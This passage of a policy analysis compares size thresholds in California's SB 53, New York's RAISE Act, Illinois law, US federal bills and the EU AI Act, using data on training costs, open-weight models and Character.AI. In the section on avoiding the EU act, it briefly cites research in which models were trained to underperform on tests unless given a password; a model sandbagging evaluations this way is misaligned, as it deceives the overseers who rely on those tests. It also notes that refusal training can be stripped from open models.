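California's first attempt, SB 1047, based its duties on the size of the model instead of the size of the company. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

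SB 53 began with a revenue threshold of $100 million, independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. By September 2025 legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and asked the state's Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead.

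The committee's one reason for all these changes is that they addressed opponents' concerns. It separately argues for two tiers on the grounds that the strictest transparency duties should fall on developers with the most resources, while every frontier developer keeps some basic ones. That supports having a second threshold but does not explain why $500 million is a better figure than $100 million.

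Dropping the audits probably weakened the law more than raising the threshold did, because it affected the largest developers too. They now report on their own compliance, much as exempt listed companies submit a management assessment without an auditor's attestation.

### Advice on choosing a measure

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. To encourage start-ups, they can exempt firms with few staff or little revenue. To prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they should look at how models perform in tests for those abilities. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, they should look at how widely people use a model.

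The report then suggests three checks. A developer should be able to find out early whether a duty will apply to it, people should agree on how to measure the quantity that triggers the duty, and outsiders should be able to verify that quantity. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, does fairly well on all three because a developer can estimate it in advance. But it is a limited guide to risk, so the report suggests using it only as a first filter to find developers that may need closer attention.

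The report also cautions against thresholds based on ordinary company measures such as staff numbers. These thresholds can miss small companies that build influential and risky models, and the report gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 follows the advice on computing power but uses revenue, a measure of the company, as its second filter. This fits poorly with the aim in the act's findings of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", because the computing threshold already exempts them. The revenue threshold instead helps smaller companies that have trained a frontier model. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future, which might require another law.

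### Three developers near the line

A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but had sold nothing, would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not need a safety framework or have to publish any risk assessment. If it used the model only internally, it would not need to produce the short report either, because that is due when a developer makes a model available to others. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but could otherwise keep what it knew about the model's dangers to itself.

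The revenue test also works with a delay. If this laboratory launched a product and earned $3 billion in 2027, it would join the upper tier only in January 2028. A parent company with enough revenue would put it in the upper tier immediately, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. Investors that don't control the laboratory aren't counted.

Suppose a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue sets up an AI team of 20. As long as the team's models stay below the computing threshold, the chain has no duties under SB 53, so the law mostly avoids covering established companies that are only experimenting. If the team trains a model above the threshold, the full duties apply because of the chain's grocery sales. That seems acceptable, since the model could do as much harm as anyone else's and the chain can afford the work. The much lighter duties for an independent laboratory with an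 identical model are harder to justify.

The third developer is a start-up that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model, meaning it trains the finished model further for a particular use. On the more natural reading, a start-up that adds 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, has no duties under the act, even if its changes remove the model's safeguards. This is because the definition of a frontier developer requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Another clause counts the operations in the original training run together with those in any later fine-tuning, and read alone it might make the start-up a frontier developer.

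Business groups wanted the act to state that the original developer's duties do not cover models that unrelated firms have substantially changed. If both this view and the natural reading are right, nobody has duties for the modified model. Lowering the revenue threshold would not close this gap, because the start-up never meets the computing test.

### The case for and against revenue

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators that SB 53 should focus on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They quoted the California Report's caution and its example of DeepSeek. These groups also wanted lower penalties and more time to correct violations, so they were not asking for a stricter law. But they were right that a company's total revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are or how much AI work it does.

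Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. This is a good reason for the computing threshold, but a poor reason to lighten the duties of a small company that has already developed a model above it.

The best argument for a revenue threshold is practical: companies already calculate revenue under settled accounting rules, and they know the previous year's figure early in the new year. Revenue is also steadier than market value, as the SEC found when it chose a threshold for listed companies, and harder to manipulate. Counting affiliates' revenue keeps a company from getting under the threshold by splitting itself up.

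Revenue is harder for outsiders to check at private companies, which often do not publish their accounts. *The California Report* warns that when companies decide whether a rule covers them, many may do nothing, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

Revenue also gives some idea of what a company can afford, but so does having trained a frontier model. Suppose a rented AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The cost of reaching the threshold is then

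10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

This figure excludes salaries and failed experiments. The hypothetical $450,000 bill for safety plans, tests and reports in the earlier example would add about 0.3% to the cost, and one ten times as large would add about 3%. Fixed costs are therefore a weak reason to exempt a company that can pay for such a training run. They will become a stronger reason if cheaper chips let much smaller companies reach 10^26 operations.

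The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Under the act, the definition of large frontier developer is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, so the department could recommend counting investors' money or spending on computing power as well as revenue. Only the legislature can change the definition.

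### A chatbot law without a size threshold

California sometimes holds small AI companies to the same duties as large ones. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, had no size threshold when Governor Newsom signed it. It applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot to people in the state. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if users could reasonably think it is, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Users can sue if a violation injures them.

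The two laws deal with different kinds of harm. A companion app with a few hundred users can harm a user as badly as one with millions, and someone in a crisis needs the same help from either. A small app causes less harm in total, so Bradford's formula might still favour an exemption. SB 243 instead gives every user the same protection, which is closer to the objection that a firm's small size doesn't lessen the harm to a victim.

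### New York's spending test and its replacement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) originally used a measure closer to AI activity. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The law also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

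Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the fines (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

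| | New York, original act | New York, as amended | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer, besides training a frontier model | Over $100 million spent on computing power for such models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
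| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

Having the same definitions in both states helps companies, because they only have to work out their tier once. But the spending test would have handled the laboratory with $2 billion and no revenue better, since a single training run at $139 million would have put it under the full duties. Outsiders would find such spending hard to check, though, particularly at a company that trains models on its own chips.

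At that price, the spending test would also have left almost nobody in a lower tier, because anyone who trained a frontier model would have spent more than the threshold. Lawmakers who want lighter duties for some frontier developers would need a higher threshold, perhaps $500 million spent over several years.

The amended act takes effect in January 2027, and its text appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). As in California, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a short report on each model, but only large developers face fines. Colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

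Large developers also have to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay for the office. The statement names their main owners, and they must renew it at least every two years. Developers that don't file can be fined $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so competitors and journalists can notice if one is missing. This partly solves the problem of verifying private companies' revenue. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

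### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois used the same template for a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, but restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. The fines are the same as New York's.

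The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). This can expose a company that skips tests it promised to run, but not one whose framework requires too little. Auditor attestation under Sarbanes-Oxley goes further, because it covers whether the controls work.

Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports. A large developer is unlikely to stop doing business in Illinois to avoid an audit, so the state's audit requirement could affect companies across the country, though it will not apply to developers in the lower tier.

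### The federal proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the tiers in those laws would remain.

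Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The duty depends on the model, so unless the law also exempted small companies, a small company with a sufficiently advanced model would need approval just as a large one would. A laboratory would not escape the duty by having no revenue, but the cost of applying and the wait for an answer would be harder on a company with one product and limited cash.

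The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the House of Representatives that also targets advanced AI, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the government did some of the evaluation, a small company might not have to pay an outside evaluator, but its own staff would still have to spend time on the process. Liability has no such fixed cost, but as Kaplow pointed out, it deters a company less if the company could not pay the damages.

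The FRONTIER Act is the proposal closest to the state laws. As introduced in July 2026, its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A later version from Representative Lori Trahan is the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

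Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". The largest developers often have the most advanced models, but a law has to specify what happens when they don't. Under a revenue test like California's, a small company with one of the most advanced models would get the lighter duties.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

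## Reduced duties for small firms in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bases a developer's duties mainly on what its AI system is for and how much harm the system could do, whereas SB 53 bases them on how much computing power the developer has used and how much revenue it has. Under the EU Act, a five-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has the same basic duties as a multinational selling the same thing. A company's size still affects how it documents its work, what help it gets and how large a fine it risks.

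The act bans a few practices for everyone, such as selling an app designed to make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit scoring, and safety parts in products such as toys and lifts. The company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, called the provider, must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Organisations that use the system, called deployers, have fewer duties. Most other AI systems carry few duties or none, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

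### Relief for small firms and small mid-caps

EU law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or total assets of up to €43 million. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 and extended much of the relief for these companies to small mid-caps. These are companies above those limits that have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or total assets of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lawmakers wanted to help companies that outgrow the small and medium-sized category and suddenly face the rules for large enterprises.

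| Relief | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for a high-risk system's technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | Yes, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority access to national test environments | Yes | No |
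| Priority access to an EU-level test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | For every kind of breach | For most breaches, but not for banned practices |

When a high-risk system needs an outside assessment, the assessor must accept the simplified form. Every provider may fit its quality management to its size, but the act still requires the rigour needed to make the system comply. Before 2026, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use the simplified version.

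The condition about partner companies could exclude many start-ups. Under the EU definition, a company that owns at least 25% of another is normally its partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. A start-up with 30 staff would lose the simplified version if a large technology company bought 30% of it.

The test environments, or regulatory sandboxes, let a company try out a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Companies that follow the agreed plan do not risk fines (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). Each EU country must have at least one sandbox, alone or with other countries, by August 2027, a year later than the act first required. Under *Article 62* (European Commission), national governments must give small and medium-sized firms help, including training and channels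 for questions, and the Commission's AI Office must provide standard templates.

In Bradford's model, most of the Act's relief for small firms lowers the fixed cost of complying with a duty while keeping most of the duty's benefit. The US exemption for small listed companies instead removes the auditor's test of their internal controls altogether.

### Fines

A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The same applies to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The examples below assume that each company's staff numbers and assets match its category.

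| Yearly turnover | Category | Maximum fine, high-risk duties | Maximum fine, banned practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | Small or medium-sized | €600,000 | €1.4 million |
| €100 million | Small mid-cap | €3 million | €35 million |
| €400 million | Large | €15 million | €35 million |
| €2 billion | Large | €60 million | €140 million |

The Omnibus reduced the jump in maximum fines that growing companies face for breaking a high-risk duty. Previously, the maximum jumped from €1.5 million to €15 million when a company's turnover passed €50 million. Now it rises gradually to €4.5 million at €150 million of turnover, then jumps to €15 million. The maximum for banned practices still jumps tenfold at €50 million of turnover, but that should discourage few companies from growing, since they can avoid the fine by not doing what the act bans.

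### Later dates for high-risk systems

The most valuable relief in the Omnibus is a delay that applies to firms of every size. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The delay will probably make compliance cheaper, because companies can follow a finished standard instead of working out for themselves what the law requires.

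Systems already on the market when the rules begin need not comply unless their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling units of the same design. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing the design significantly, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

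The final law also kept more of the duty to train staff than the Commission proposed. Companies must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### No size exemption for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Its provider has to write technical documentation, give information to those companies, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

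The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk because of its abilities.

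The line is a tenth of California's. At the chip price assumed in the earlier example, reaching it would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A common rule of thumb for estimating the operations is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters, the size of Arcee's, would cross the line after about 4 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time. If this one used 20 billion, it could train on more than 80 trillion tokens before crossing, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a small developer has the heavier duties.

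The articles on general-purpose models contain no exemption for small firms, and the Omnibus did not add one. The laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue, which California puts in its lower tier, would have the full EU duties once it put its model on the European market. The act's preamble does call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, at a cost that is not excessive, in a passage that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109* reproduces. A preamble guides how courts and officials read a law, but it cannot remove a duty that the articles impose.

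Small firms that provide general-purpose models also lose their protection from the higher fines. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine any provider of such a model up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million under this article, but at most €300,000 for breaking a high-risk duty. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company, but lawmakers have not explained why one limit is 50 times the other.

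Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which should save a small company some legal work. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the European Commission expects few providers to need it. The act also calls for the code's reporting commitments to reflect a signatory's size, and artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions separate performance indicators for small and medium-sized firms. This could reduce a small company's paperwork, but the company would still have to evaluate a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

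Open models get more relief than small firms do. A provider that publishes a model's parameters under a free licence, along with information on its design and use, does not need to write the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This exemption would help a large company that publishes its models as much as it helps a small one like Arcee. It does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

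### What small firms still want

ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, had lobbied for the extension to small mid-caps and welcomed the Omnibus. It also sees the delay and the wider opportunities for testing as gains. Its main complaint is that the final text gives no comparable relief to companies that build general-purpose models or build on them.

ACT adds that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper, and says it can cost hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. Much of that would be a one-time cost, as with the €400,000 estimate. The group also wants more templates and practical tools. It warns that there may be too few approved assessors by December 2027. A shortage would most hurt companies with only one product, if they cannot sell it until an assessor is free.

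### Whether the relief weakens protection

Under the act, a small firm's AI systems have to meet the same requirements as a large firm's, so its customers and job applicants get largely the same protection. The reduced duties could still do harm if the Commission's simplified form leaves out details that an authority needs to spot a fault.

The lower fines are a bigger concern. A company with €5 million in turnover can be fined at most €150,000 for breaking a high-risk duty. The lowest estimate in the Commission's cost study for setting up quality management was €193,000, so a company that cared only about money might risk the fine. But the simplified version of quality management should cost less, and authorities can also take a system off the market, which would be a much greater threat to a company with one product.

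Eguiluz and colleagues make a broader case against loosening AI rules, arguing that if governments wait until the harm is obvious, the technology may be too well established to change. One of their examples is a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court found in 2020 to violate human rights, partly because of its secrecy. They wrote before the Omnibus and count the act's support for small firms among its strengths. Their argument therefore applies more to the delay than to simpler paperwork, since the delay gives companies another 16 months to sell hiring and credit systems that may never have to comply.

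### Ways around the act

A company gains little by staying small to get this relief, because its main duties stay the same. It can't easily split itself up either, since the EU definitions count the staff and turnover of linked companies. It has better opportunities to avoid duties in how it describes its product or its role. In a 2025 study of these opportunities, Yew and colleagues describe three ways to practise what they call avoision, which is following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

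A company might try to stay outside the act by having a person make the final decision and arguing that the software only gives advice, so it isn't an AI system. People tend to follow such advice, so the danger would remain, but the argument would probably fail because the act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations. A company outside the EU might instead have staff abroad read the system's output and send only their own decisions to European customers, which is harder to rule out.

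A company can also claim an exemption. The act still excludes systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Yew and colleagues expect some firms to label commercial work as research and let the results end up in products. Others might publish a model under an open licence but leave out what people need to use it, or make it too expensive for most people to run.

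The third way is to get into a category with lighter duties. A company could avoid the rules for high-risk education systems by selling a teaching tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. It could train a small model on the output of a large one to stay below 10^25 operations, or spread training over many devices to make the operations hard to count. The Commission can also consider a model's abilities, so a developer might choose tests on which the model does badly. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to do worse on a test unless the user entered a password.

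Almost all of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues say there was little record of such conduct under the act when they wrote, and they rely mainly on precedents from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules treated it as a light truck, which faced lighter requirements. The study is a good checklist for regulators, but it doesn't show how many companies will try any of this. Large companies probably have more scope to do so, because setting up a research arm or an office abroad takes money and lawyers.

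One of these strategies, defining a system's intended uses narrowly, could hurt small firms directly. Yew and colleagues expect sellers to do this because a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The Omnibus now requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, warnings about known faults and technical access, and lets authorities fine it for refusing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large seller can include this prohibition in its terms, and a small company that adapts the system for hiring anyway would have to meet the high-risk duties without the seller's help.

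## Whether the danger of an AI model depends on the size of its developer

Under California's $500 million threshold, a small developer has lighter duties even after it has trained a frontier model. The EU gives small developers of general-purpose models no such exemption. Bradford's argument for exemptions supports California's approach only if the harm a developer can do grows with its size. This would be true if small developers built less dangerous models, or if fewer people used their models.

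### What it costs to train a capable model

In 2024 there were good reasons to think only giant companies would build the most dangerous models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than any start-up, university or open-source group could raise. Governments could then concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield added that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

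Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many operations went into training various models and combines each model's test results into a single score. The costs below are based on the operation estimates and the chip price assumed earlier, $2 an hour, and exclude salaries and failed experiments.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Computing cost | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
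| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $690 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | 148 |

The last four scores are too close to rank, because each has a margin of error of several points. Kimi K2.5 roughly equalled Grok 4 within seven months, with about a ninetieth of the computing power. The estimate of Grok 4's computing power is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used about nine times as much as Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing power.

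Both Chinese models fall below the 10^25 training operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the same estimates, even GPT-5 falls below California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI lists no estimate for most of the leading models released since GPT-5, so outsiders often cannot tell whether those models cross either threshold.

Using a given ability gets cheaper too. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on short hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released five months earlier. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. The saving was smaller for another pair of models, which cost $15.17 and $6.12 per task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on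 a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best models in a year or less.

### How far open-weight models trail the best

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are a fair but imperfect guide to what developers with modest revenue can build. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. The company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. If Z.ai's revenue doubles again this year, as it has every year since 2022, that revenue will still be less than half of California's threshold.

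But Z.ai's market value was $65 billion in July 2026, so the company is small only by revenue. The best American open-weight model comes from Amazon, which is also a large company. These examples don't show that a 30-person developer like Arcee can keep up with larger ones.

Researchers measure an open model's lag as the time since a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it for general ability on December 3, 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it for hacking. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in five fields, partly with questions it keeps private.

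| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 | Raschka |
| Best open models from January to May 2026, on average | General ability | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 | General ability | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Barry |

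The estimates differ partly because they use different test questions. Developers can train on public tests, on purpose or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it more capable. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer figure is probably more accurate for work that a model has not seen before.

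The evidence is less clear on whether the gap is closing. The British institute measured a gap in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, but in the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

For an exemption, the length of the lag matters more than its trend. Suppose the best closed model becomes able to break into a well-defended company network, and open models follow eight months later. During those eight months, a law that exempts developers with little revenue still covers every model with this ability. After that, exempt developers can have models that do the same, which is a danger unless defenders have used the time to fix their networks. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions once a year, and most of the lags in the table are shorter than that.

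### Fine-tuning and copying a stronger model

Developers build a model in stages. The first stage, which has usually taken most of the computing power, produces a base model that has learned to continue text. Later training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. A developer that can download a good base model only has to pay for the later stages.

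Much of a model's ability can come from those stages. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. Yet GLM-5.3 topped Barry's ranking of open-weight models for hacking. Z.ai had described its hacking ability as "emergent", meaning it appeared as the model got better at programming.

A developer can also copy a stronger model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. The copying model learns to produce the same worked solutions, which the original developer may have needed long and expensive trial and error to get. Suppose a start-up buys a million answers, averaging 5,000 tokens, at an invented price of $10 per million tokens. That costs $50,000. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token on those answers takes

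6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 operations

At $2 per chip-hour, this costs less than $1,000. It also takes about 1/17,000 of the operations in the EU's threshold, so even a much larger copying effort would fall far below it.

A model that copies a stronger one learns only from the answers the stronger one gives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of copying, called distillation, may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so much worse at hacking than the leading American models. Closed models often block requests for attack code, which would leave fewer such answers to copy. If that is the reason, ordinary skills spread to small developers faster than dangerous skills do. But GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on this, because hacking ability can grow out of ordinary programming skill.

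### Where the largest firms still lead

The most capable models still come from a few very large or very well-funded companies. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was for a model to run code of its own choosing, which Kimi K3 never did and the leading models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

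This is good evidence that the first model with a new and dangerous ability will come from a big developer. That would justify giving big developers the heaviest testing duties if only the first such model mattered.

However, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. This means anyone can now download a model with an ability that only a few closed models had until recently. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a bank, because the simulated network had no defenders.

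A later result is closer to real conditions. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal with $1,000 needs only a model that can do this, even if better models exist.

Open models also raise a problem that has little to do with the developer's size. Once the parameters are public, anyone can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model. This applies to Amazon's model as much as to Z.ai's. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk cover certain closed models and reportedly no open ones.

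### Character.AI

A small company can also do harm with a model that isn't especially capable, if enough people use the model. Character.AI lets users create and talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company, said it had more than 20 million monthly active users. It had 86 staff before 66 of them went to Disney in 2026, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Even 86 is well under the 250 staff at which a company stops being small or medium-sized in EU law.

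Families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). One case concerned a 14-year-old. Kentucky's complaint also accuses the company of exposing minors to sexual content and encouraging self-injury. These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in a suicide. But none of the alleged harms requires a model that can hack or design weapons, only one that people enjoy talking to.

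The founders had wanted to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people. Futurism reports that the company gave up that aim under a later chief executive, Karandeep Anand. According to 404 Media, it later added content restrictions, age verification and a lot of advertising. Some users complained that a replacement model was duller. The restrictions may have made the service safer, but they came after the first lawsuit over a death.

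Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", a phrase that doesn't show how much the lawsuits contributed. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was also spending far more cash than it took in. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. When it filed, Character.AI hoped to find a buyer that would keep the platform running, and said it would close the platform otherwise.

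Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion by 2023. Its collapse illustrates Kaplow's point that lawsuits deter small firms less because they may be unable to pay damages. Anyone who wins damages from a bankrupt company usually has to share what is left with its other creditors.

One case can't show how often small AI companies harm their users, and this one is well known because it went so badly. Most small companies have few users, so reach probably grows with size on average. But staff numbers are a poor guide to reach, because a software company can serve millions of people with hardly any employees. Revenue is a better guide but also unreliable, since a service can be free or, like Character.AI, lose money despite a huge audience.

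### What developers publish about their tests

Lighter reporting duties would matter less if small developers published their test results anyway. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it gave results for programming but none for hacking, resistance to attacks that take over the model while it works, or safeguards against misuse. CAISI supplied the missing results about three weeks later. It found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model so far, and that the model never refused in ten tests of whether it would help build attacks. By then anyone could have downloaded the model, so the findings came too late to affect the release.

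Some of CAISI's findings were favourable. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests and resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. Z.ai could have published results like these, so its silence does not necessarily mean that it was hiding something. It may not have run the tests.

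Developers' published results can make their models look better than they are. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 model about two months behind the leaders, a quarter of the lag that CAISI found. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models for programming, but CAISI's private test put it significantly below an older Claude model. Under a reporting duty with no outside check, both claims would have gone unchallenged, much as a management assessment does when no auditor tests it.

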